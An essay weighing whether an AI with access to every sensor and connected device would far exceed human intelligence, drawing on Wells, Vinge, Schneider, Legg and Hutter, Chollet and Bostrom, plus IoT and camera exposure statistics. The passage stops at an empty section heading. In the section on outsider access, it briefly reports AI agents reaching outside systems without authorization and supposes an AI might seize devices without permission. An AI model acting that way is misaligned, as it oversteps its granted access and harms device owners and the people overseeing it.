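# Would an AI connected to every sensor and device far exceed human intelligence?

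## The claim, where it comes from and what it assumes

According to the access argument, an artificial intelligence (AI) that could draw on all recorded knowledge, and on every camera, vehicle, robot and measuring device with a network connection, would be far more intelligent than humans because of that access. Novelists, computer scientists and philosophers have published related ideas since the 1930s. The argument also shapes many people's idea of superintelligence, the usual word for a system that far outperforms humans in nearly all fields of thought.

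A novelist makes the claim in *Humans Are No Longer In Control!* (2024), a blog post about the novel *Destiny of a Free Spirit*. In the story, the internet turns into a sentient AI without any human action. It can use all the knowledge accessible online and every connected device, including sensors, cameras, vehicles and robots, and with these resources it "clearly vastly surpasses human intelligence". This statement is about a fictional AI, and the novelist gives no argument for it. The post also contains a real forecast, a probability of over 90 per cent that a super-AI arrives by 2100, which the novelist supports with the progress of AI programs at chess, at imitating faces and voices, and at writing prose. The post therefore mixes the question of how capable AI programs are becoming in themselves with the question of how much a given program would gain from a connection to the world's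 devices. Chess results have no bearing on the second question.

### Published versions, 1938 to 2026

H. G. Wells complained in *World Brain* (1938), a collection of his lectures and essays, that exact knowledge existed on many of the questions governments were getting wrong, but nobody had brought it together where it could affect decisions. He saw this as a failure of organisation and proposed a permanent World Encyclopaedia. Its editors and summarists would correspond continually with every university and statistical bureau, digest what they received, and publish the results as reference volumes and textbooks. Microfilm would let them keep copies in Peru, China or Iceland, so that no single war could destroy them all. Wells called this "a complete planetary memory for all mankind".

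Wells's scheme included the part of the access argument about knowledge, but it had no machine mind. People would do the thinking and get the benefit. Wells also saw a difficulty that later writers tend to pass over. Librarians and scholars had already collected and indexed a great deal by 1937. He said the step from assembling knowledge to digesting it was obvious but "considerable and difficult".

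Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, applied the idea to machines in *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. He listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, computer interfaces might become so close that their users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence emerged before 2005 or after 2030, an estimate he based on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He mentioned connected devices in only one sentence, writing that if networks spread into "ubiquitous embedded systems", it may seem as if human artefacts as a whole had suddenly awakened.

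By 2010, Vinge was treating the devices as a separate route, which he called Digital Gaia. In a conference talk that year, he defined it as the "extreme ubiquity of networked sensors/effectors/logic", both free-standing and embedded in people and their artefacts, and rated it a credible path (Vinge, 2010). His notes for the talk don't include a mechanism by which ubiquity would lead to intelligence, and he referred his audience to Karl Schroeder's novels for a picture of the outcome. The "logic" in the definition is computing that the devices do locally, so Digital Gaia doesn't need a central AI that watches every feed.

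Five years later Alex Pentland, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in *The Global Artificial Intelligence Is Here* (2015) that such an AI already existed. He said its sensors included credit cards, land-use satellites, mobile phones and the typing of billions of web users. He compared its brain to a worm's: some nodes link some sensors to some effectors, but the whole is "far from what you would call a coordinated intelligence". Pentland counted laws and bureaucracies among the system's older programs, so his "artificial intelligence" is largely human government with better instruments, and he worried about who controls it.

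The security technologist Bruce Schneier made a similar comparison to the body in *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot* (2016), likening sensors to eyes and ears, the devices that act on the world to hands and feet, and the software in between to a brain. A smart thermostat, for example, goes through the whole cycle when it measures the temperature, detects who is in the room and sets the heating. Schneier argued that such things together form a world-sized robot, which people are building without realising it. He expected that this robot "won't have a single mind", because corporations and governments will control large parts of it and individuals small parts, and its behaviour will result from millions of tiny goals. Pentland and Schneier both had the premises of the access argument but did not draw its conclusion.

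The philosopher Susan Schneider has set out the most explicit argument in this family. The Global Brain Argument of Schneider, in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), goes as follows:

1. AI continues to get smarter until one or more "hyperintelligent" systems exist.
2. At least one of these is a global brain: it has an extensive, integrated internet presence of global scale, and it includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines.
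3. People become nodes of that system, both sending information to it and receiving feedback from it.
4. If the first three premises hold, these "wired in" people are part of a global brain.

The conclusion is that they do become part of one. "Hyperintelligent" covers both superintelligence and what Schneider calls a savant system, which combines extreme abilities with serious deficits. She classes current chatbots as savants because they can draw on much of the internet within seconds but also make facts up. On that reading, the first premise is already true.

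Schneider's working definition of a global brain has five parts. The system must be a complex adaptive system, such as an economy, whose many interacting parts adapt and together produce behaviour that no one planned. It must draw on a significant amount of internet content. It must have many of the cognitive and perceptual capacities of a human brain, such as attention, memory and face recognition. It must include nodes, which can be data centres, cameras, positioning systems or human users. Finally, it must either set and pursue its own goals or be controlled by an organisation, in which case Schneider calls it "leashed in". A video camera on a beach is a one-way node because it only sends data. A person on a social media platform supplies data and receives content chosen using that data, and this two-way exchange is why she thinks many people meet the third premise now. She leaves open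 whether the second premise is already true, because a global brain could have capacities hidden from public view, but expects it to become true within five to ten years if current trends continue.

In the access argument, the system's intelligence comes from the first premise, about progress in AI. The cameras and internet content help make the system a global brain, but the argument doesn't rely on them to make it intelligent. Schneider's conclusion is about the place of humans in the network and doesn't rank minds. She does warn that AI services of competing firms might coalesce into "emergent ultra-intelligent systems", but by emergence she means the weak kind, in which facts about the whole are unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. A stock market crash is unexpected in that sense too, so weak emergence is no more reason to expect higher intelligence than new kinds of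 confusion.

More recent writing in the tradition includes people in the system. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a planetary prediction system, describes the global brain as humans, institutions, networks and machines that together sense, learn and coordinate. Francis Heylighen, who has written about the global brain since the 1990s, partly agrees with the access argument. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that no amount of computation can give a system a much broader understanding of the world than the data it already holds, so new knowledge requires sensors, robots, satellites and microscopes. He adds that collecting meaningful data takes intuition, hypotheses and a sense of what matters, which he thinks humans working together supply best, and that no independent AI could do it alone. His point about data is hard to dispute, but his claim about independent AI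 is a prediction that depends on his wider thesis that language models lack drives of their own. An AI that chose and ran its own experiments well over a long period would be evidence against that prediction.

### Does the network become a mind, or does a mind receive the network?

These writers describe two different events. In one, connection makes the network itself intelligent. In the other, engineers have already built a capable AI, and someone gives it access to the network. Vinge distinguished the two in 1993 and again in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, where "AI research succeeds" and "the internet itself attains life and intelligence" are separate scenarios. The novelist combines them, describing an internet that wakes up spontaneously and can then use its component devices as resources.

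The awakening version is difficult to assess because none of these writers says how large a network must be to wake up, or how connecting things would produce reasoning that none of the parts had. This leaves an investigator with nothing to measure. The internet has grown for decades, and even the novelist grants that in 2024 it was not yet a fully formed AI, though that does not prove that an awakening is impossible. The version with a ready-made AI is easier to test, since one can connect an existing system to more things and see whether it gets better at anything.

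### How a camera feed reaches a present-day AI

Today, the AI in such a test would most likely be a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The model is a trained neural network, which consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to compute an output from an input. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, compares the outputs with the data, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text and often images. Whatever the model has learned is then stored in its weights. Running the finished model on new input is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

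Models read and write in tokens, each roughly a short word or a patch of a picture. To produce an answer, a language model estimates how probable each possible next token is, given everything before it, and picks one of the likelier ones. It then adds that token and repeats the calculation. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The question, any documents or pictures, and the answer so far must all fit inside it.

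Suppose a road authority connects a motorway camera to such a model. The camera is a sensor, a device that measures something in the world and reports it, like a microphone or a thermometer. Software cuts each picture into patches, converts them to tokens and puts these into the context window. Inference turns the tokens into an output, such as a message that a lorry is blocking the left lane. If the authority has also connected an actuator, the message can trigger it to lower a barrier and close the lane. An actuator is any device through which a system changes the physical world, such as a motor, a valve, a vehicle or a robot arm.

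An hour later, newer pictures have pushed those of the lorry out of the context window, and the model retains nothing of them. The software around it can save a note to a file and load it again. But to get the morning's traffic into the weights, the authority would need to train the model further or use continual learning, which updates a model's weights from experience while it is in use.

"Connected to every camera" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that the model can call up any feed on request, that it is processing all of them now, or that it has learned from all of them. A search engine user already has something like the weakest of these, but the popular claim is persuasive because it suggests the strongest.

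Models have meanwhile become very capable without access to the world's cameras and vehicles, though many can search the web. Heylighen, writing in August 2026, calls their answers virtually indistinguishable from those of an intelligent human with very deep and broad expertise, and their store of knowledge immensely greater than any individual's. He notes impressive recent results in proving and disproving mathematical conjectures, a task that sensors do not help with. On open-ended research questions, he reports initial indications that AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) still do significantly worse than humans. Schneider attributes the earlier jump from barely coherent sentences to high exam scores mainly to larger systems. Such gains come from the model, since connections cannot explain why one model beats another that has the same connections. To find out what access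 adds, one has to compare the same model with different connections.

### The five premises

With these terms the argument can stand in full. Intelligence here means, roughly, the ability to solve problems across many fields.

1. Access: the AI can reach the data and the devices.
2. Compute: it has the computing power to process what they send.
3. Integration: it can combine the many streams into one usable picture.
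4. Conversion: having that picture makes it better at solving problems.
5. Asymmetry: people do not gain as much from the same network.

The conclusion is that the AI is far more intelligent than people. Each of the five premises holds to some degree, but "far" is justified only if all five hold to a high degree. Even if the argument fails, AI might still pass the human level through training alone, in which case the sensors would have contributed little.

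The argument fails if one of the earlier premises is missing. Hospitals, carmakers and shopkeepers own the records and cameras, and an AI without access to them is an ordinary model with web search. If the AI has access but too little compute, the footage goes unwatched, like the recordings a shop wipes every week. In 2015, Pentland found that integration was missing. A billion thermostats, each well run by its own chip, don't become more intelligent together unless somebody builds a system that combines them.

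The argument depends most on conversion, which the popular statement omits. More observation clearly helps with some problems. Pentland says that satellites have alerted people to deforestation, and that statistical analysis of healthcare, transport and work has produced a network that can track pandemics. Other problems, such as the mathematical conjectures, do not depend on observation at all, and many depend on it only partly.

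Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running very fast would gain any human insight from a thousand years of doggy living. His example was about speed, but the same doubt applies to input. A dog that could see through every camera on Earth would see far more than other dogs and presumably understand about as much as they do. Current models are very different from dogs, and a system that already reasons at an expert's level may get much more out of an extra feed. But then the value of the feed depends on the system's reasoning, which access was supposed to supply.

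The claim compares the AI with "human intelligence" without specifying which humans, so the comparison can be unequal. The AI could be compared with one person with no tools, a person with a computer, an institution such as a weather service, or humanity as a whole. It would easily outperform a person without tools, but so would a person with a phone. Vinge thought in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the maximum score on any existing written intelligence test, even without a network connection. Wells meant his planetary memory for everybody. If the same network also makes people and institutions more capable, the AI's lead shrinks by the amount they gain.

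There are decent reasons to expect the AI to keep some lead. Schneider cites the classic finding that human working memory holds only about three to seven chunks of information, so a person with a million camera feeds could still watch only a few at a time. Vinge observed in 2010 that the human side of any network is limited to a few billion people, while the machine side has far more room to grow. Geoffrey Hinton and Yuval Noah Harari point out that machines can also pass what one of them learns directly to the others. None of these reasons shows how large the lead would be, and it could be much smaller against an institution with thousands of staff and its own computers than against a single person.

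## Intelligence, knowledge, perception and power

In discussions of access, the word "intelligence" often covers four things, and how much of the AI's lead would be in intelligence depends on which of them are counted. Perception is taking in information about the present state of the world through sensors. Knowledge is stored information that a person or system can use. Power is the ability to change things. Intelligence, as before, is roughly the ability to solve problems across many fields. A night guard with forty monitors perceives more of an office building than its architect does. The architect knows more about the building, and the caretaker with the master keys has more power over it. These differences don't show which of the three people is the most intelligent.

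The access argument says that cameras and records would give an AI perception and knowledge, and that vehicles and robots would give it power. It then concludes that the AI would far exceed human intelligence. This step may seem natural because these things often grow together in people. A child who reasons well picks up more knowledge and may later hold more power. In a machine, engineers can add them separately. For example, connecting a camera to a language model does not change the model's weights.

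### What a new camera does to the score

In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence generally enough to measure people, dogs, robots and chatbots on one scale. They condensed a range of expert definitions into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then expressed it mathematically.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent is a rule that takes the whole history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. In one of their examples, a player guesses each round how many of two 50-cent coins will land heads, and a correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time and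 earns an average of 50 cents a round.

The universal intelligence of an agent is a weighted sum of its performance over all environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, upsilon of pi, is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$.
- $\mu$ is one environment, such as the coin game. The sum runs over $E$, the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
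- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

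The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a polynomial that fits those four numbers equally well gives 58. Legg and Hutter take this preference for simplicity to be part of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

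Now suppose that a high-speed camera over the table shows the player how the coins are about to land. A player who uses the preview wins a dollar every round. A player whose rule is "always guess one head" ignores the preview and still averages 50 cents a round. In Legg and Hutter's terms, the camera has replaced the coin game with a different environment that has more informative observations, but the agent is the same rule as before. The sum $\Upsilon(\pi)$ already includes both games, with and without the preview, so installing the camera doesn't change it. The agent's reward in the game it is playing can rise, but only if its rule could already use a preview. This is true however the environments are weighted, so the dispute over Occam's razor doesn't affect it.

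Legg and Hutter give another example in which the intelligent choice leads to failure. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for a yes and loses it for a no. After twelve rounds, yes is the intelligent answer, but the questioner will shoot the player for a yes in round thirteen. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern may say no and live. A camera that revealed the gun would save the intelligent player's life without making that player more intelligent.

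Two of their other toy environments give the agent nothing to observe. In one, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous action, so it has to remember what it just did. In the other, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and collect a much larger one on the way down, so it has to plan ahead. Some agents do far better than others in both environments, and no sensor would help the ones that fail.

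Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter also could not say where people would come on the scale. Much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses, and they thought some machine learning algorithms might score as well as people or better. The formula helps to show what access changes, but it can't establish that an AI with that access would be far more intelligent than humans.

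### Where the agent ends

This result depends on counting the camera as part of the environment. One could instead count the program and camera together as the agent, which would receive light from the environment and turn it into actions. Legg and Hutter's definition allows this because it places no limits on what goes on inside an agent. The combined agent follows a different rule from the program alone and can score higher wherever there is something to see, but it would still do no better in the two environments with blank observations.

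The philosophers Clark and Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if people would call it thinking had it happened inside. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with the button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. The player and button form a coupled system, which performs worse without the button, much as it would after the loss of part of the brain.

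Clark and Chalmers extended the claim to beliefs with a story about two people going to a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in the notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. They list four features of his case: he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information, he accepts it automatically, and he consciously accepted it in the past. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary.

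By this standard, whether a network of cameras is part of an AI's mind depends on how the AI uses it. A model that calls up a motorway camera once, on request, is like a traveller with a guidebook, and Clark and Chalmers would be much less inclined to credit a belief in that case. A system that constantly consults its feeds and acts on them without further checks is much closer to Otto. The open web is a weaker candidate than a trusted camera, because a system that automatically accepted everything on it would believe a great deal of nonsense.

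Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, objects that Otto's notebook lacks important functions of human memory, which reconstructs the past and helps regulate what a person believes. Clark and Chalmers can answer that the notebook entry still guides Otto's actions as a belief does. But the objection has some force against an archive of all human records, because much of the work in using one is sorting what is true and relevant from the rest.

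If the cameras connected to an AI count as part of its mind, the maps and messages a person constantly relies on must count as part of theirs. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought that for most users the internet would fail their test of what counts as part of the mind, except for those who were unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. That exception now describes many people with a phone. An AI with its whole network must therefore be compared with a person who has these tools.

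### Skill that data can buy

Access could also change the program itself, if engineers train a model on what the sensors record. The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed a definition that bears directly on this case. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. In a slightly shortened notation, his formula for the intelligence of a system over a range of tasks is:

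$$I = \underset{T \in scope}{Avg}\left[\omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\omega_T$ the value one places on solving it and $\theta_T$ the level of skill that counts as solving it. $C$ is a curriculum, a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. $P$ stands for priors, the relevant information built into the system, and $E$ for experience, the relevant new information it receives during training. $GD$ is generalisation difficulty, a number between 0 and 1. It is zero when the simplest program that handles the training situations perfectly is also good enough for the test, and it grows with how much that program would need to change. If two systems solve equally difficult tasks to the same standard, but one needs three times as much information in total, it scores a third as high.

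Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that stores situations with the right action for each. In a new situation, it uses the action for the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, the table could master any video game. But more data would never improve its ability to deal with unfamiliar situations, because that depends on how it judges which situations are near each other. In his words, more data is a way to "buy" performance. He thought the deep learning models of 2019, which were much weaker than today's, were conceptually similar to such a table.

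Suppose a carmaker trains a driving system on footage of every road in Europe. The system probably gets better at driving. But $E$ rises, because much of the footage is relevant and new, and $GD$ falls, because the footage already covers most of what the test drive contains. Both changes lower the score for that course of training, so the system has gained skill without gaining intelligence in Chollet's sense. Footage irrelevant to the task doesn't change the score, because $E$ counts only relevant information.

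Not everyone accepts that intelligence is efficient learning. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) calls such efficiency a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that adding training data does little to satisfy Chollet's definition, but warns that his ARC-AGI tests may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Legg and Hutter don't count efficient use of computing resources as intelligence. They say a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. But they point out that their measure rewards agents that learn quickly from data, so their definition and Chollet's largely agree on the point that matters for access to sensors and devices.

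*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. This definition is more favourable to the access argument because it includes both flexible reasoning, which psychologists call fluid intelligence, and accumulated knowledge and skills, which they call crystallised intelligence. An AI that had learned from all the world's records and feeds would be more intelligent in the crystallised sense. This is a legitimate use of the word, but "more intelligent" then largely means "knows more", and one would still need a reason to expect that the AI could solve problems unlike any it had learned about.

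### Speed, numbers and tools

*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarises the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguished. One is speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Connecting an AI to sensors and devices does little to produce this form, because the connections do not make its processor run faster. Looking up an answer can save the time of working it out, but a person with a library gets the same benefit.

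A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together, and adding more of them or organising them better can improve it. It is especially good at tasks that split into parts. Access to sensors and devices could contribute most to this form of superintelligence. A car with its own driving model is a small intellect and a person with a phone is a larger one, but a camera is not an intellect. Connecting a hundred million such cars and people would supply the intellects, but someone would still have to organise them. To meet Bostrom's definition, the whole must also vastly outperform every existing cognitive system across many general fields. Those systems arguably include the world's scientific community, which already has a network.

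A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, however long they take. Access to sensors and devices would not produce one by itself, but training on their data might. People have a talent for making sense of visual scenes, and a model might learn a similar talent for patterns in radio signals or satellite readings that people have no aptitude for perceiving. This ability would be stored in the model's weights, so the model would keep it after the feeds were disconnected.

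Bostrom thought that the architecture of the brain explains a good deal of human achievement. According to *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a page from the same reading group, he pointed to the skills of isolated hunter-gatherer bands, which do well without belonging to a giant collective intelligence. The comparison also supports the opposite emphasis, because members of such a band have much the same brains as engineers, whose additional abilities come mostly from tools, training and other people.

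Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish "intelligence", the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological artefacts. They write that human intelligence has not changed much over historical time, while human techne has improved considerably. A sailor with satellite navigation, for instance, can find harbours that a better sailor in 1500 would have missed, without being more intelligent.

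Most of what access gives an AI is techne in this sense. A defender could accept that and conclude instead that the AI would have far more techne than humans, which would be a serious claim about what it could do. But the comparison then has to include human techne, and hospitals, armies and weather services have a lot of it. Chollet similarly concedes that people can solve a wider range of problems by pooling their efforts and using external resources, though he calls the increase incremental.

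Jebari and Lundborg also observe that techne varies more between individuals than intelligence does. They infer that machines would overtake human techne gradually rather than in a sudden explosion, and that human organisations could keep control. A machine would presumably outdo a poorly equipped person long before it outdid a well-equipped institution. But their inference is weaker than their distinction between techne and intelligence. A machine could cross even a wide range quickly, because software can acquire a new tool as soon as someone gives it a password.

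### One line for all minds

Anyone who calls such an AI "far more intelligent than humans" also assumes that both can be placed on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that such a scale exists. Building one, they say, would require dividing all cognitive work into types of task, weighting each type, measuring performance on each and combining the results. One person could do this and give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another could choose different types and weights, with equally good reasons, and get a very different number. The human benchmark also shifts. For example, people stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines had mastered it.

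On this view, AI is a "strange intelligence" whose strengths and failures, like those of Schneider's savant systems, don't match the human pattern. A system can therefore make odd mistakes without being stupid, or score high on an IQ test without being broadly capable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that optical illusions often fool people, yet no one concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

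Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument rules out only some comparisons. If a system did better than people at every task, it would come out ahead however the tasks were weighted, and a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would come close to that. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is much more likely to be better than people at some tasks and worse at others as long as machines and brains are built differently, though this forecast could be wrong. Even if it is, unevenness matters for the access argument. An AI that owed its advantage to the network would almost inevitably be uneven, because access improves performance on some tasks and not on others.

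### Two reasoners and four tasks

A thought experiment with two AI systems can separate the effect of access from the effect of reasoning. The weak reasoner can search text and match pictures reliably but can't follow an argument for more than a step or two. The strong one reasons like an expert in every field. Each system is run twice, once with only a written description of the problem and once with the whole network: all published text, every live feed and every hospital record. The network supplies only data, not extra processors or other people's programs. The entries in the table are judgements, not measurements.

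| Task | Weak, no network | Weak, whole network | Strong, no network | Strong, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a new theorem | Fails | Fails, with a long list of related papers | May succeed | May succeed sooner |
| Find a lost child | Fails | Usually succeeds | Gives good advice on where to search | Succeeds, with fewer false alarms |
| Win a game of chess | Loses | Loses a little later | Plays well | Plays slightly better |
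| Contain an epidemic | Fails | Counts cases and misreads them | Knows what to look for but has no figures | Can advise well |

Nobody has published a proof of the theorem, so the weak reasoner can't look one up. If somebody had, the weak reasoner would succeed by finding it, as would a patient student. The strong reasoner saves time by finding a useful result in the literature, but it has to work out the new steps itself.

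The lost child is the opposite case. A five-year-old in a yellow raincoat has wandered off in a railway station. The description doesn't indicate which platform the child is on, and no amount of reasoning can change that. Even AIXI, Legg and Hutter's ideal agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected reward, would have to guess which platform to search first. A simple picture-matching program with access to the station's cameras could find the child in a minute. Better reasoning would help a little if several people were wearing yellow raincoats or the child had taken the coat off.

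In chess, both players can see the whole position, so a camera adds nothing. Records of earlier games help with the opening, but after that the reasoner has to work out its own moves. If the network also includes programs, even the weak reasoner could beat any human player by passing on a chess engine's moves. It would have gained techne, as would a ten-year-old who did the same. Changing the rules on the morning of the match would expose the difference between this techne and intelligence. Legg and Hutter remark that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still be formidable under new rules, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. A weak reasoner relying on a chess engine would have the same problem as Deep Blue.

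A system can also perceive something without being able to reason about it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a self-driving car could not submit a valid chess move even with the board in full view of its camera.

Tracking an epidemic takes both good reasoning and access to data. A weak reasoner with access to every laboratory sees positive tests triple in one town and raises the alarm, although the town has only opened three new test centres. A strong reasoner would know to check how many people were tested, but without the network it has no figures to check. Reasoning and data are much more useful together than either is alone, and for this task the same data helps a strong reasoner more than a weak one. Even then, the result is only advice. Containing the epidemic also takes power, in the form of vaccines, staff and the authority to close a school, which a good forecast does not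 provide.

Tasks like the epidemic are the best examples for the access argument, since much of medicine, farming and logistics resembles them more than it resembles chess. In those fields a very capable AI would gain a great deal from the world's sensors, but so would a health ministry with competent epidemiologists and access to the same laboratories.

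## Who holds the sensors and devices

The thought experiment with two reasoners assumed that the AI had every live feed and hospital record. In practice, somebody owns each feed and can refuse to share it. To access them all, an AI would need consent from a vast number of owners, or a way to get access without it.

### How many there are

Analysts use the term Internet of Things (IoT) for connected devices such as meters, cameras, smart speakers and shelf labels, usually leaving out phones and computers. Two firms estimate that there were about 21 billion IoT connections at the end of 2025. Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026) builds its figure from country-by-country forecasts for more than 250 applications. IoT Analytics (2026), which tracks connections, gives 21.1 billion.

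The two firms' totals agree partly by luck, since their figures for devices on mobile phone networks differ widely. Transforma Insights counts 2.4 billion, while IoT Analytics puts them at 22 per cent of its total, according to IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025), which comes to about 4.6 billion. The OECD notes that the IoT has no official internationally agreed definition, so two firms can easily count different things. The total is therefore reliable only as a guide to the scale.

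The familiar figure of a billion surveillance cameras comes from a 2019 forecast by the research firm IHS Markit. The firm expected the number to rise from 770 million to a billion by 2021, with just over half in China, according to Biometric Update's *Surveillance cameras to reach 1 billion by 2021*. IHS Markit's *Video Surveillance Installed Base Report* (2019) draws on shipments the firm had tracked since 2004, but shipments don't show which cameras still work. The count also includes analogue cameras, many of which are cabled to a recorder and have no network connection of their own. ABI Research's *New Advancements in AI and Edge Computing Energize Commercial Video Surveillance Market* (2023) forecasts 1.2 billion cameras for 2030. Either growth slowed sharply after 2021 or the two firms count differently.

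The analyst firm Berg Insight estimates that 338 million cars had an active built-in connection at the end of 2025, according to I-Connect007. Electronics Media's *Connected Car Forecast* gives a higher number for a year earlier, 362 million, perhaps because it includes cars whose connection nobody has activated. Even the higher number is only about a fifth of the cars on the road. The share will rise as old cars are scrapped, since 83 per cent of new cars in 2025 had a connection.

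### What an outsider can reach

Very few of these devices are openly accessible. *Bitsight Identifies Thousands of Security Cameras Openly Accessible on the Internet* (Cruz, 2025) describes a security company's scan of the whole internet, which found just over 40,000 cameras streaming live without a password, about 14,000 of them in the United States. If there are a billion cameras in the world, that is one in 25,000. Some owners had made their cameras public on purpose, to show a beach or a birdhouse. According to 404 Media, the researchers did not try to guess passwords, so the scan missed every camera that still has an easily found factory login.

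*Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) reports 68,243 operational technology devices reachable from the public internet. Operational technology is the computing that runs industrial machinery such as pumps and production lines. Some of these devices were probably honeypots, decoys that imitate real equipment to attract attackers.

Devices in homes have been harder to reach from the internet, largely by accident. Under IPv4, the older system of internet addresses, a household usually has one public address. Its router shares that address among all the devices inside and, by default, blocks incoming connections that no device inside started. The newer system, IPv6, has enough addresses for every device, so this protection can disappear. *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?* (Rye, Levin and Beverly, 2025) reports responses from 14.9 million addresses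 inside home networks in 144 countries, including those of thousands of iPhones and smart lights. The study also reached eleven times as many HP printers as Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, finds on the entire IPv4 internet.

A device can answer a message without giving the sender control of it. A printer, for example, may acknowledge a message and still reject the job. But Rye and colleagues limited their search for ethical reasons, so an intruder without those limits could find more devices. Weak protection is also common among the devices that outsiders can find. In *Unconsidered Installations*, Dahlmanns, Heidenreich and colleagues (2024) found 6,658 IoT installations reachable over IPv6, and only 39 per cent of them had any access control.

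A capable AI might connect to sensors and devices without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had accessed outside systems without authorization. Intrusion is a poor way to reach every sensor and device, though, because owners who notice it can disconnect the device or change its credentials, and the AI would keep losing access.

### What keeps the rest closed

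The most general barrier is ownership. Consumers have almost 60 per cent of IoT devices, according to Transforma Insights, and most of the others belong to businesses. A supermarket's sales figures are valuable partly because the supermarket across the road can't see them, so neither chain has a reason to give them to an AI that serves both. The AI services are proprietary too, and Schneider calls today's internet "a hodgepodge of fairly unintegrated programs".

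Many devices are also hard to reach for physical reasons. About 80 per cent of devices use short-range radio such as Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or Zigbee, so they need a nearby phone, router or hub to reach the internet. Battery-powered devices often sleep most of the time to save power.

Even when a device responds, an outsider may not be able to interpret its data. Factory controllers use several protocols, and in one of the most common, Modbus, a device returns numbers from numbered slots, without labels or units. The number 417 might be a temperature, a pressure or a count of bottles. The engineer who set up the machine knows which, but may not have written it down.

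Much of what sensors register never leaves them. Berg Insight estimates that the average connected car used about 6.2 gigabytes of data in 2025. That is 17 megabytes a day, or roughly half a minute of high-definition video, and it includes downloaded music and software updates. Some cars also upload over Wi-Fi at home, which the estimate may not cover. Even so, most of what a car's cameras capture probably stays in the car until newer images overwrite it. An AI with permission to use a camera still couldn't recover last month's view if the camera kept no recording.

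Five network operators managed 83 per cent of the world's mobile IoT connections in 2024, and China Mobile alone had 44 per cent. An AI installed at these companies could access traffic from billions of devices, but it could not read encrypted data without the key. It could still learn when a device sent a message and how long the message was. Encryption is far from universal. Dahlmanns and colleagues found TLS, the standard encryption method on the web, in only 6.2 per cent of the installations they discovered. However, their sample consists of devices that strangers could find, and well-run systems are probably harder to find.

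### Law, borders and lost dogs

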